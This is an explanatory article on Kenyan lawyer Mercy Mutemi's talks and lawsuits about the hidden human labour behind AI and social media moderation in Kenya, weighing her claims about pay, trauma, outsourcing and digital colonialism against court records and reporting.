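# Mercy Mutemi's interviews and talks on AI's hidden labour and digital colonialism

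## Mercy Mutemi's work and her public appearances

Mercy Mutemi is a Kenyan lawyer who sues technology companies over their treatment of workers and users in Africa. She founded the Nairobi law firm Nzili and Sumbi Advocates and is executive director of The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan legal advocacy organisation. Her best-known clients are former contract workers in Nairobi who removed violent and sexual posts from Facebook. In interviews and talks, she draws on their experience to make a broader argument that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on harmful, badly paid work in Kenya, that the arrangement resembles colonial extraction, and that Kenya's nickname as a technology centre, the "Silicon Savannah", hides it.

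### Moderators, labellers and the firms that hire them

Content moderation means reviewing posts, images and videos against a platform's rules and removing those that break them. When a Facebook user reports a video, it can enter the queue of a moderator, who watches it and decides whether to delete it or leave it up.

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching categories to text, images or video so that an AI model can learn from them. In CBS News's reporting on Kenyan workers, labellers tag cars and pedestrians so that self-driving vehicles learn not to hit them, and circle abnormalities in medical scans so that software learns to recognise disease. The term "data workers" covers both labellers and content moderators. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores companies on working conditions, writes that AI relies on "vast amounts of hidden human labour", by which it means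 the cleaning, labelling and checking of data. Mutemi also includes content moderation, which Fairwork's list omits.

Few of these people work directly for the company whose product they maintain. An outsourcing firm, or business process outsourcing (BPO) company, hires workers to do another company's tasks. Mutemi told Isobel Cockerell of the news site Coda Story that a large technology company negotiates a contract with the outsourcing firm, which has a registered office in Kenya, and that the firm then advertises the jobs under its own name. Her cases repeatedly involve two such firms, Sama (formally Samasource) and Majorel, which now belongs to Teleperformance.

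### From internet access to Meta

Mutemi started her law firm at 25. In October 2026, she told the Kenyan newspaper Business Daily that senior lawyers had warned her that the firm would fail and that a young woman should wait.

Her early technology cases were mostly against the Kenyan state. Her speaker biography for re:publica (2024), a digital conference in Berlin, listed several of them. She was asking the courts to declare internet access a basic right, because Kenyans now need it to reach government services. She had helped challenge the Huduma Namba, a biometric identity scheme, and the Device Management System, which raised surveillance concerns. She was also contesting the "fake news" offences in Kenya's computer crime law, which the authorities had used to arrest critics, and defending media houses against lawsuits over their investigative reports. She regards the internet access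 suit as the most important of these cases, according to *Mercy Mutemi, Nzili and Sumbi Associates*, a profile by Foxglove, the British non-profit that supports her cases against Facebook's parent company, Meta.

In *Outsourced But Not Out Of Mind*, a June 2025 episode of the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech, Mutemi grouped the suits against the government with those against Meta by asking who holds power over the internet. Her answer was governments and big technology companies, and she said neither puts users first. She also connected internet access with AI, complaining that people were discussing the training of algorithms when at least half of the population was not yet online.

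When Mutemi recorded that podcast, the host introduced her as managing partner of her firm. By March 2026, she was issuing statements as executive director of The Oversight Lab. The Lab works through strategic litigation, meaning lawsuits that aim to change the rules for many people besides the client. It targets what she calls "structural and systemic problems in how tech AI is structured in African countries", as Owuor reported in *Mutemi* (2026).

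The Lab also works on legislation. Mutemi had earlier petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to amend the Employment Act to better protect people doing harmful digital work. By 2026 she was fighting amendments to the same Act. BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC* (2026), a statement from the Lab on a Kenyan bloggers' site, mentions a suit the Lab brought with the Africa Tech Workers Movement. The two groups objected that the amendments would give companies like Meta immunity for violating workers' rights and that the Senate had not consulted the public.

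### Three cases against Meta

Daniel Motaung, a South African, worked for Sama in Nairobi, moderating Facebook posts. In May 2022 he sued Meta and Sama, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union busting, as Nothias recounts in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (2026). Mutemi joined the case through what she calls an accidental meeting. Motaung had told his story to TIME magazine, and through the article he came into contact with lawyers in Britain, who needed a colleague in Kenya.

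The second, larger suit followed Meta's decision in January 2023 to close the moderation centre that Sama ran for it. More than 200 people lost their jobs, and in March about 185 former moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel. They allege unfair dismissal and say Meta told Majorel, its new contractor, not to hire people who had worked for Sama. Mutemi calls the dismissals retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit. She infers this from their timing, and the moderators still have to prove it. In 2025 she said the court had combined the two labour cases.

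The third case concerns Facebook's users. In December 2022 two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and a Kenyan organisation, the Katiba Institute, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court. They allege that Facebook's algorithm spread hatred and incitement during the war in northern Ethiopia from 2020 to 2022, and that the company did too little to remove it. Abrham had reported two posts that revealed the location of his father, a university professor. Both were still up a month later, when men in special forces uniforms shot the professor outside his home, according to a lawyer at the campaign group Global Witness, writing on allAfrica.

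Kenyan courts have ruled that all three cases can go ahead in Kenya. In March 2026 the moderators were still waiting for a trial, so their allegations remain unproven.

Press coverage often confuses the cases. Coda Story had to correct its interview with Mutemi, which had attributed a ruling in the moderators' case to the Ethiopian one. Nothias counts 183 moderators, the number in the court's title for the case, while Mutemi and most reporters say 185. The reported sums are even less consistent, and it would be unwise to rely on them. Musambi (2024) writes in *Kenya*, an Associated Press report, that the moderators are seeking $1.6 billion, while Nothias gives 1.6 billion as the size of the fund that the Ethiopian petitioners want for victims. Others value the Ethiopian case at $2 billion or $2.4 billion.

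These cases made Mutemi known abroad. TIME (2023) put her on its TIME100 Next list, an annual selection of emerging leaders, and introduced her through all three cases. The list is separate from the magazine's better-known TIME 100, though some outlets, including Coda Story, have confused the two. Business Daily named her in its "Top 40 Under 40" the same year.

### Talks and interviews, 2024 to 2026

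In May 2024 Mutemi spoke twice at re:publica, to people who follow digital politics in Europe. Her half-hour talk on 29 May was about lawsuits. In the abstract of *Shaping Africa's Digital Future through Litigation* (2024), Mutemi wrote that Big Tech's involvement in Africa was "reminiscent of a colonial period". She based the comparison on how companies moderate content in Africa and on their export of "inferior and dangerous algorithms" to the continent. She gave Ethiopia as her example of the damage. Both grounds came from her Meta cases and concerned social media.

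The other session was a meetup with the campaigner Julia Kloiber, where the audience could talk directly to moderators. In *Unfiltered*, the announcement for the meetup, Kloiber and Mutemi blamed the moderators' working conditions on "Big Tech and Big AI" and called for safer AI as well as safer social media. So they were already raising AI in 2024, although the meetup was held to discuss moderation.

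Labelling data for chatbots became a subject of its own in the Coda Story interview. The article is undated, but it treats a September 2024 court ruling as recent and calls the 2023 TIME list "last year's", which places it in the last months of 2024. Coda's editors presented the Kenyan cases to an international readership as a threat to the outsourcing model behind Meta's global business. When Cockerell asked how labelling for a chatbot works, Mutemi used ChatGPT as her example. She said Kenyan labellers had to read and categorise descriptions of sexual violence so that the model would learn to recognise such material and refuse to produce it. She also listed clients who had worked for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, through Sama, and for Scale AI, an American supplier of training data, through the company RemoTasks. Her complaint about colonialism now extended beyond Facebook to include the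 skills that Kenyans fail to gain from this work.

Two interviews with Mutemi appeared within a week in June 2025, a couple of months after the High Court let the Ethiopian case proceed. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society organisations, published the first on 12 June for a readership made up largely of activists. In CIVICUS Lens' *The Algorithm Increases Harmful Content's Reach* (2025), Mutemi sorted her three cases into labour rights and algorithmic harm, and set out what the Ethiopian petitioners want: a fund for victims, a working way to escalate complaints about dangerous posts, and algorithms that suit the risks and languages of different African communities. She ended by saying that many of the people who train the world's algorithms are in Africa, and that African governments and civil society should use that position to demand fairer terms. The earlier interviews had presented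 African data workers mainly as people who suffer harm, while this one also presented them as a source of bargaining power.

A week later she was guest host on Ctrl-Alt-Speech, a podcast for people who work on online speech and platform safety, many of whom know moderation from the companies' side. She gave her fullest account so far of how she came to the three cases and how they were connected. The host, Ben Whitelaw, also asked about an article she had written for Al Jazeera a few months before. He summarised it as arguing that Africans were "digital cannon fodder" for Meta in a war on harmful content that the company had never been committed to fighting, and asked what had led her to that view.

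She replied by discussing the three cases together. She said Meta's contractor brought moderators from several countries to a single centre in Nairobi, where they had too little time for each decision and too few colleagues who spoke the relevant languages. As a result, incitement stayed online and harmed the moderators' home communities, while the moderators themselves fell ill. Throughout this, she said, advertising revenue kept coming in. She attributed both harms to a badly structured moderation system that keeps the platform clean enough for advertising. Her lawsuits have yet to establish that link, but it explains why she treats an employment dispute and a killing in Ethiopia as parts of one story.

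Elsewhere in the episode, Mutemi also criticised companies other than Meta. She faulted YouTube for paying creators less when their viewers are in Africa, and TikTok for keeping its creator fund closed to some African countries. She connected the recruitment of moderators with the case of a Sierra Leonean teacher whom criminals had lured into a scam compound in Myanmar with a false job offer. She linked both to African governments' enthusiasm for "digital jobs", which in her view had outpaced any policy to protect the people who take them.

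Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses had brought data labellers to the centre of Mutemi's public work by the spring of 2026. In February two Swedish newspapers reported that workers at Sama in Nairobi were labelling footage from the glasses, including scenes of people having sex and using the toilet, to train Meta's AI to interpret what the glasses record. On 6 March The Oversight Lab asked Kenya's data protection regulator to investigate. The regulator confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating, as Tongola reported in *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses* (2026). In the Lab's statement Mutemi called Kenya "a training ground for exploitative and harmful AI". Meta then ended its contract with Sama, saying that the firm did not meet its standards, and on 16 April Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 employees, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*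 (2026).

On 23 April, a week after the notices, Mutemi spoke on Radio Generation, a Kenyan station, this time to the public from which the outsourcing firms recruit. She called the people losing their jobs "workers who train AI" and asked why Sama was dismissing them when the whole world wanted such work. She then described the Facebook moderators of 2022 the same way. Owuor reports her saying, "A content moderator is essentially an AI training worker."

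That sentence has a practical basis. Mutemi had explained on Ctrl-Alt-Speech that moderators had to match each post to one very specific sub-rule, partly because their choices would teach an algorithm to catch similar posts later. On her account, a single decision both removes a video and produces a labelled example. Still, the word "essentially" hides a real difference. The people who tagged the glasses footage were only making training data, whereas a Facebook moderator was also policing a live platform, with consequences for users like Abrham's father. The difference also matters in court, because all three Meta cases are about moderation, and winning them would not by itself prove anything about the pay or treatment of labellers.

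Business Daily interviewed Mutemi on 15 October 2026 for a profile aimed at Kenyan business readers. The profile began with her career, including her decision to open a firm at 25. It listed her role as executive director of The Oversight Lab before her role as founder of Nzili and Sumbi.

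## The human work behind AI as she describes it

Mutemi usually describes data work from the worker's side, beginning with a vague job advertisement. The job turns out to involve violent or sexual material, and a secrecy agreement stops the worker from talking about it. Managers allow about a minute for each decision and punish mistakes. Anyone who complains loses the job and struggles to find another. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

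### Recruitment and secrecy

Mutemi told Cockerell that outsourcing firms deliberately hide the client's name and do not tell applicants that the job is content moderation. On Radio Generation she mentioned a man who took an administrative job and later found himself reviewing harmful content, as Owuor reports. She wants people who do dangerous work to have agreed to it knowingly.

Misleading recruitment seems to affect some moderators, but not all. Documents obtained by the news site openDemocracy confirm that Teleperformance's Nairobi office moved at least one worker from customer service to moderation. The worker said they had moved under pressure. Two other moderators there had knowingly applied for moderation jobs, but they knew colleagues who felt deceived. Teleperformance denied using fake jobs to recruit moderators and said it briefs employees clearly at every stage of hiring. Archer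 (2026) reports in *How tech workers can spot deceptive recruitment in Kenya* that some recruiters advertise "content moderation" by name, while others offer "AI work" or "administrative support".

Workers sign non-disclosure agreements once they are hired. Mutemi compares the effect to Stockholm syndrome, because people know the job is hurting them but are too afraid of the agreement to speak. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) draws on court records in which 30 former workers describe Sama's Facebook operation. They allege that the agreements threatened them with legal action even after they had left. Moderators typically could not discuss the work with family or friends, and many felt unable to tell a therapist what was making them ill. Sama also told staff by email to pass journalists' questions to its press office. Many companies do the same, but an agreement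 that keeps sick people from explaining their illness is far more serious. Sama did not answer Odongo's questions.

### Time limits, penalties and dismissal

On Ctrl-Alt-Speech, Mutemi said moderators had 60 or 70 seconds for each decision. An earlier Coda Story feature gives the same range for an Ethiopian moderator in Nairobi, who reviewed hundreds of posts in an eight-hour shift. According to the court records Odongo read, the limit started at 70 seconds and later fell to 50. In that time a moderator had to read the post, find any violation, make a decision and apply a label.

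In eight hours, a moderator who used the full time allowed for every decision could make at most about 410 decisions at 70 seconds each, 480 at 60 seconds or 576 at 50 seconds. Breaks, meetings and counselling would lower these figures. The limit may also have been looser than it sounds, because Odongo mentions "average handling time" as one of the measures. Under an average, a moderator could watch a three-minute video to the end by rushing several other decisions.

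Mutemi says that a wrong or slow decision led to a salary cut. Kenyan workers give a similar account in *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They describe software that scores their speed and accuracy, and managers who use the scores to decide bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. A moderator from Tigray, the Ethiopian region at the centre of the war, said the system kept flagging ambiguous posts about the conflict, which lowered his scores and his bonus. These workers lost bonuses rather than salary, though the difference may matter little to someone who relies on the bonus to pay rent. AlgorithmWatch collected the testimony through a confidential survey and does not give the number of respondents, so the testimony cannot show how common the penalties are.

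In the last step, which Mutemi calls "use and dump", firms dismiss workers who complain and then blacklist them. Her blacklisting claim depends heavily on the moderators' allegation about Majorel's hiring, which is still unproven. There is broader testimony that outsourcing firms put workers "on the bench", leaving them unpaid between contracts while they wait for a call that may never come. Workers described this to both AlgorithmWatch and Fairwork, and some told Fairwork that fear of the bench kept them from raising problems.

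### The ChatGPT example

When Mutemi moves from social media to chatbots, her main example is ChatGPT. The TIME journalist Billy Perrigo had investigated the Kenyan workers' role in building it for *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), using internal documents, payslips and interviews with four Sama employees. Perrigo reported that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had learned from hundreds of billions of words taken from the internet and was prone to producing violent, sexist and racist text. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that much material by hand.

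To train a second AI system to detect toxic text, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama for labelling. Around three dozen people worked there in separate teams on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, reading each passage and assigning it to a category. From many of these labelled passages, the detector learned to recognise similar text that nobody had labelled. OpenAI confirmed that it eventually built the tool into ChatGPT, and that the work also helped it remove toxic text from training data.

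Mutemi simplifies the process when she describes labellers teaching ChatGPT itself to recognise and refuse a request for sexual violence. Perrigo describes a separate detector that checks ChatGPT's output before it reaches the user. Mutemi's central point still holds, because people had to read the worst material before a machine could recognise it.

Her chronology is wrong, however. She told Cockerell that the first version of ChatGPT contained a lot of sexual violence and that labellers cleaned it up after its release. OpenAI signed its contracts with Sama in late 2021, and Sama delivered its last batch of labels in March 2022. ChatGPT came out that November. The model with the known problem was GPT-3, and she appears to have confused the two. The correct order arguably strengthens her case, since OpenAI had the workers' labels before it had a chatbot to release.

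It does not show that ChatGPT depended on Kenya in particular. OpenAI does not name its suppliers and may have used other labelling firms. The Sama project was also small. OpenAI valued it at about $150,000.

Sama told the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, in *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, that it had not completed its pilot project with OpenAI and did not currently work on ChatGPT. Both statements are consistent with Sama having supplied labels for several months. Sama cancelled the work eight months early, after OpenAI asked it to collect images that included illegal categories. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Employees told Perrigo that managers had attributed the cancellation to TIME's exposé of Sama's Facebook work, published that same month.

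### How far moderation is AI training

OpenAI's detector shows where Mutemi is right to call a moderator "essentially an AI training worker". OpenAI borrowed its method from social media companies such as Facebook, which had already used labelled examples to train systems to detect hate speech. A moderator who matches a post to a sub-rule produces the same kind of example as a worker who marks a passage as sexual abuse, and a system can learn more from that match than from a decision to delete alone.

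The OpenAI labellers had more time for each decision than the moderators, who were policing a live platform. Three of the labellers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or roughly two to four minutes for each. Sama said the number was 70, which allows nearly eight minutes each. The slower pace was not necessarily easier, since a passage could be well over 1,000 words long.

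"AI training" also covers much more than detecting harmful content. People give feedback to correct and guide a chatbot's behaviour, and many of Sama's employees label images for self-driving cars, shops and farms. Some of these labellers may never see a violent picture. Evidence that Facebook moderation causes trauma is therefore of little use in judging their health, even though they may share the moderators' low pay and short contracts.

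### The petition to parliament

In July 2023, four former labellers on the OpenAI project asked Kenya's National Assembly to investigate. Truthout reported that Mutemi announced the filing on Twitter on their behalf. The press generally called the four "content moderators", although they had labelled text for an AI system.

Kenyan moderators who worked on ChatGPT complained that their temporary contracts had not properly described the job, according to *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023). They also said they had received no psychological support and had developed severe illnesses, including post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and insomnia. They wanted parliament to investigate Sama and similar firms, look into the labour ministry's role, and withdraw the licences of companies that exploit young workers. They also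 proposed a law on the outsourcing of harmful technology work and asked parliament to recognise exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard.

The petitioners spoke for a slightly larger group than Perrigo had described. The Guardian reported that 51 people worked on Sama's OpenAI account, while Perrigo put the number at three dozen. His figure covers the three text teams, and The Guardian's includes people who reviewed some images, which may explain the difference. Both figures measure the size of the workforce, not how many people signed the petition or were examined by a doctor.

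The petitioners worded their claim about psychological support too strongly. The four employees Perrigo interviewed said that counselling existed, but that sessions were rare and unhelpful because managers wanted more output. Two said they could attend only in groups, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama denied that sessions were limited to groups and said licensed therapists were available individually or in groups at any time. Knowing which services Sama offered doesn't resolve the dispute, which is about whether people under pressure to meet targets could use them.

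OpenAI told TIME that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling and refuse any task without penalty, and that it had set no productivity targets. In its response to the petition, reported in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, the company called the work challenging and immensely valuable, and said that it should be done "humanely and willingly". It did not respond to the petitioners' specific claims about illness and missing support. Sama told The Guardian that it agreed with calls for fair employment and believed it would already comply with any new law.

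More than three years later, the petition has no known outcome. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026), with entries up to 20 August, lists 118 petitions, none about Sama, OpenAI or data workers. The list skips some petition numbers from 2023, so the absence of the labellers' petition does not prove that parliament rejected or ignored it. The list does include a petition to ban TikTok that reached the Assembly in August 2023. A committee reported on that petition in 2024, and the House adopted the report in February 2026.

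Two of the four petitioners, Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi, have since helped write the paper *Auditing African Content Moderators’ Working Conditions* (2026), which uses the European Union's data protection law to examine those conditions.

### Pay

Mutemi says the workers do not earn enough, but she usually gives no figure. For the OpenAI project, Perrigo reported take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour. Most of the labellers were junior "agents" with a basic monthly salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings, then about $170. They also received a monthly bonus of about $70 because of the explicit material. An agent who exceeded every target could earn $1.44 an hour, and only the senior staff who checked the agents' work could earn $2.

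Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax. The two accounts are only 14 cents apart at the low end but differ much more at the high end, and Sama declined to say which jobs paid that much. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said that this rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders.

Perrigo compared these wages with the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour, and the agents' pay fell below it. However, his figures for the agents are after tax, while legal minimum wages normally apply before tax, so the real gap was probably smaller.

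The pay figures for Facebook moderators are less clear. Odongo reports that workers received roughly 21,000 shillings a month, but also cites court documents that put pay in Kenya at about 283 shillings, or $2.20, an hour. At that rate, a person would earn 21,000 shillings in about 74 hours, less than half of a full-time month, so the two figures cannot both describe full-time basic pay. Allowances might account for some of the difference. The same documents give $18 to $20 an hour for moderators in other countries. Meta says it requires its contractors to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support".

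### Diagnoses among Facebook moderators

The strongest evidence for Mutemi's claim that the work destroys people's health comes from her court case. In December 2024 her firm filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. Of the 185 former moderators in the case, 144 volunteered for assessment, and Kanyanya classed 81 per cent of those 144 as having severe PTSD, as Stockwell reported in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (2024). He examined them about a year after they had stopped moderating. His affidavit, in an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes many as still "in a precarious emotional state". Odongo adds that at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication, and that Kanyanya considered the moderation work the main cause of their conditions.

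People who feel ill may be more likely to volunteer for an assessment, but that alone cannot explain the result. Eighty-one per cent of the 144 people assessed is about 117. Even if none of the 41 claimants who stayed away had severe PTSD, the rate among all claimants would still be 63 per cent.

So far, the reports are good evidence that a large group of former moderators was very ill, but weaker evidence of how much of the illness the job caused. The claimants were suing over their health, one psychiatrist made the diagnoses, and the press accounts mention no comparison group and no record of the workers' health before they joined Sama. Some moderators also came from Ethiopia, where the war was threatening their families. A trial would let Meta's lawyers question Kanyanya on these points.

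Meta declined to discuss the diagnoses because of the lawsuit. It said its contracts set expectations for counselling, training and pay, and moderators could blur graphic content or view it in black and white. Those settings might make an image less disturbing, but a moderator still has to work out what it shows. Sama did not respond to CNN, which first published Stockwell's report.

### Fairwork's assessment of Sama

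Most of this evidence concerns content moderation, which Sama stopped doing in March 2023. Fairwork's 2025 assessment covers the data annotation that Sama continued to do in Kenya and Uganda. Fairwork scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. To assess Sama, it studied public documents, questioned managers and interviewed 32 people, giving priority to current employees and those who had left within the past year.

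Sama took part in Fairwork's assessment but did not let the researchers visit its Kenyan and Ugandan sites or survey its whole workforce. Fairwork found interviewees through unions, worker groups, other contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with complaints. Fairwork does not present the interviewees as a representative sample. A missing point means only that Fairwork lacked enough evidence to award it.

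Sama scored three, down from five in 2023. It earned points for paying at least the minimum wage, safe conditions and decent contracts. The lower score does not necessarily mean that the jobs got worse, because Fairwork gave credit for promises in 2023 but this time counted only working policies and promises that had produced concrete improvements. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 earlier commitments, though it found that some conditions had improved.

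Several findings match Mutemi's description. Workers reported unpaid overtime, bullying and a fear of losing their next contract if they complained. Sama offered no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for several years. In August 2025 it raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, about $238, which was above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of what a worker with dependants needs.

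Sama can improve working conditions when outsiders press it. After Fairwork raised the unpaid overtime, the company changed its policy to count compulsory meetings, wellness sessions and corrections to earlier tasks as paid time. It also added work-related mental illness to its workplace injury policy. Workers on casual contracts still had no paid leave or private health insurance.

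## Her case that Big Tech's role in Africa is colonial

When Mutemi calls Big Tech's role in Africa colonial, she is referring to who gains from the arrangement and who sets its terms, not to rule by a foreign state. She told Cockerell that Kenyans train algorithms for companies such as Tesla and Walmart, but that too little value comes back. She also said that the work teaches no transferable skill and that Kenya does not negotiate as an equal. In her abstract for re:publica, she added that companies export worse algorithms to Africa.

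### What leaves Kenya and what comes back

Mutemi told ITWeb Africa in 2023 that Kenyans had had enough of being "big tech's cash cow". She said companies extracted huge profits, sent them overseas, and left the young workers whose work had produced them "jobless and broken". In a short 2024 interview for re:publica, *#rp24 speaker Mercy Mutemi*, she spoke of African youth "on whose broken backs and brains Big Tech is built".

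The ChatGPT project gives her case some support, since the labellers took home only a small part of the hourly rate that OpenAI paid Sama. But Sama had other costs to cover, and some of the difference presumably stayed in Kenya, so the hourly rates are not enough to work out how much money left the country.

The "cash cow" remark also conflates two ways a company can make money, saving on wages by hiring Kenyans and selling advertising to reach Kenyan users. Mutemi relied on the second when she argued against Meta in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), at the Court of Appeal of Kenya. She told the judges that Facebook had millions of users in Kenya, earned revenue from them and paid digital service tax to the Kenyan government. She needed the tax as evidence that Meta does business in Kenya, but it also means that some of the revenue comes back, so her wording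 to Cockerell, that "not enough" comes back, is easier to defend.

In Mutemi's interviews, the resource that companies take is mainly labour, whereas critics of digital colonialism often focus on personal data. The data that leaves Kenya in her examples consists largely of labels that workers add, as when staff at Sama tagged footage from Meta's glasses. Workers earn a wage for this labelling, and the client keeps the improved data.

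Mutemi says companies break the work into labelling tasks without teaching anyone how AI works. The ChatGPT project fits that description, since a labeller could have sorted passages for months without learning how the detector used the answers. Some Kenyan staff also checked quality and led teams, which may have taught them more. The best test would be what former labellers went on to do, but Mutemi gives no figures on that. Plenty of other routine jobs also teach little, and few people would call a garment factory colonial just because it does not train its machinists to design clothes. Her complaint is stronger against the Kenyan government, which presents this work as a step towards a technology industry.

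Mutemi argues that bargaining is unequal because companies can tell Kenya to accept the work on their terms or lose it. Meta has twice left a supplier, ending its moderation and glasses contracts with Sama. Yet Mutemi also told CIVICUS Lens that Africa's central role in training algorithms gives its governments leverage. Both claims can be true if companies need workers to train algorithms but can find them in several countries. Kenya would then have little leverage alone, and African governments would have to agree on minimum terms together.

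### The academic idea

Researchers had developed the comparison before Mutemi made it in her interviews. In "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that Western technology monopolies seek control over African societies that resembles colonial power but relies on AI products instead of brute force. She wrote that imported systems carry the values of the societies that built them, hold back local products and leave the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure.

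Birhane is mostly concerned with the Africans on whom companies use these systems, while Mutemi begins with the Africans who help to build them. They agree that imported technology often suits Africa badly and that dependence on it hinders local development. Mutemi also describes a supply chain, with named companies and contracts, that a court can examine.

### How the outsourcing chain works

Mutemi described the outsourcing chain in most detail on Ctrl-Alt-Speech. By her account, Meta, in Menlo Park, California, makes a deal with Samasource in San Francisco, which sets up a branch in Kenya. The Kenyan branch hires the moderators, but she said the two American companies make the decisions about moderation in San Francisco, and Meta fully controls the system in which the moderators work.

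The corporate structure is a little more complicated than Mutemi's description of firms "run from the U.S." suggests. According to a February 2023 ruling published by Kenya Law, Meta told the labour court that Sama's Kenyan company was a subsidiary of Samasource International BV, registered in The Hague. Managers in San Francisco could still have run the operation, but the Dutch company adds another layer between worker and client. Majorel does not fit her description at all, since the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says it is based in Luxembourg.

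Mutemi argues that tech companies use the outsourcing chain to control whom a worker can sue. She told Cockerell that Meta, TikTok and OpenAI deliberately have no registered office in Kenya. The outsourcing firm does have one, so an injured worker can sue it more easily than the client. She concluded that such firms "purely exist for the cover of escaping liability". The Oversight Lab was still making this argument in November 2026, when it called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the Lab's view that the current model leaves workers to pursue a contractor.

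"Purely" is too strong, because outsourcing also lowers wages and spares the client from recruiting and managing thousands of people. But companies do use the arrangement as a defence, and Nothias describes technology companies in this position as "both fully present and strategically absent". Meta's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that Motaung worked for Sama, that Sama accepted full responsibility as his employer, and that a court could not bind Meta to a contract it had never signed. OpenAI gave a similar answer about the ChatGPT labellers.

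Mutemi argues that companies should be responsible for the outsourced work they control. At the Court of Appeal, she cited an earlier Kenyan judgment that a company which assigns and supervises outsourced work is still liable when the work harms someone. Nothias reports that a labour judge held Meta to be the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts on Facebook's own software.

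That finding did not settle whether Meta employed the moderators, which the Court of Appeal left for trial. The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports that, in a separate decision, the court set aside Justice Byram Ongaya's orders on their working conditions because he had issued final orders at a preliminary stage. Mutemi accepted on Ctrl-Alt-Speech that the courts had yet to decide who employed her clients.

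### Worse service for African users

Her other examples concern the platforms' users. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech she said that Facebook's rules put English first. A threat in Swahili slang might be obvious to Swahili speakers but could look harmless when translated literally, and the moderator had to judge it by the English standard. Moderators who saw the problem had no direct way to get the rule changed.

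She applied the same criticism to Ethiopia. Calling people animals is often an early sign of mass violence, she said, and Facebook's standards did not recognise it. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that users commenting on the posts about Abrham's father called him a "snake" and urged others to act quickly. But Mutemi also said that the posts clearly broke Facebook's existing rules, because they incited violence and exposed personal details. If so, better rules might not have saved him, and the failure would lie in enforcement, which she blames on understaffing and time pressure.

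Gathimba gives evidence that the problem went beyond staffing. She writes that Facebook preferred what it called "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals could hurt "meaningful social interactions", a measure it used to increase engagement. Ethiopian organisations in Facebook's trusted partner programme, which lets local groups report dangerous posts, said the company responded complacently. One recalled staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". Meta says it invests heavily in moderation and works with partners who have local knowledge.

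Slow moderation in Ethiopia shows that Africans got worse service only if Facebook acted faster elsewhere, and the petitioners have the United States as a comparison. They want Meta to demote violent incitement, starting with the emergency steps it took after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, according to Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case*. The attack took place during the Ethiopian war, so if Facebook had tools for reducing dangerous content and used them only in the United States, the petitioners would have a good argument for discrimination. The Institute is a party to the case, though, and the court has yet to test the claim.

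Mutemi's example of unequal pay is less convincing. YouTube pays creators according to where their viewers live, so a video with a million views in Kenya can earn less than one with 200,000 in the United States and Europe. She suspects this is because of where YouTube's advertisers are, but called this a theory. Whitelaw, the host, responded that advertisers pay more to reach some audiences than others, and that a platform might say it can do little about that.

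She answered that everyone joins YouTube on the same terms and that creators cannot control how many advertisers Google recruits in their country. She would find different rates fairer if creators had paid different fees to join. Google's sales effort does affect what a Kenyan creator earns, but by her own description the rate depends on the viewer, so a Kenyan with American viewers would get the higher rate. African creators lose most because their audiences are more often African, which is a real disadvantage but not the deliberate exclusion that "discrimination" suggests.

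TikTok's creator fund is a better example, because TikTok closed it to some African countries. Mutemi added that American creators also profit from African viewers, since the algorithm promotes Western videos to them. That may be true on TikTok, but on YouTube the low rates she complains about would make African viewers worth little to American creators too.

### Her answer in Kenyan law

Mutemi's legal response focuses on where a company acts. Moderators in Nairobi decided whether posts about Ethiopia stayed online, so she argues that their decisions had to comply with Kenya's constitution, even if the harm occurred in Ethiopia. The constitution protects freedom of expression but does not extend that protection to propaganda for war, incitement to violence or hate speech. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech, she said the central question in the Ethiopian case was whether a private company can profit from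 violating human rights in Kenya.

She contrasts this with the United States, where a law called Section 230 shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. She said Rohingya refugees who sued Facebook there over violence in Myanmar lost in the first court, partly because of that law and partly because they had sued too late. She argued that Kenya offered an alternative that began with the people harmed.

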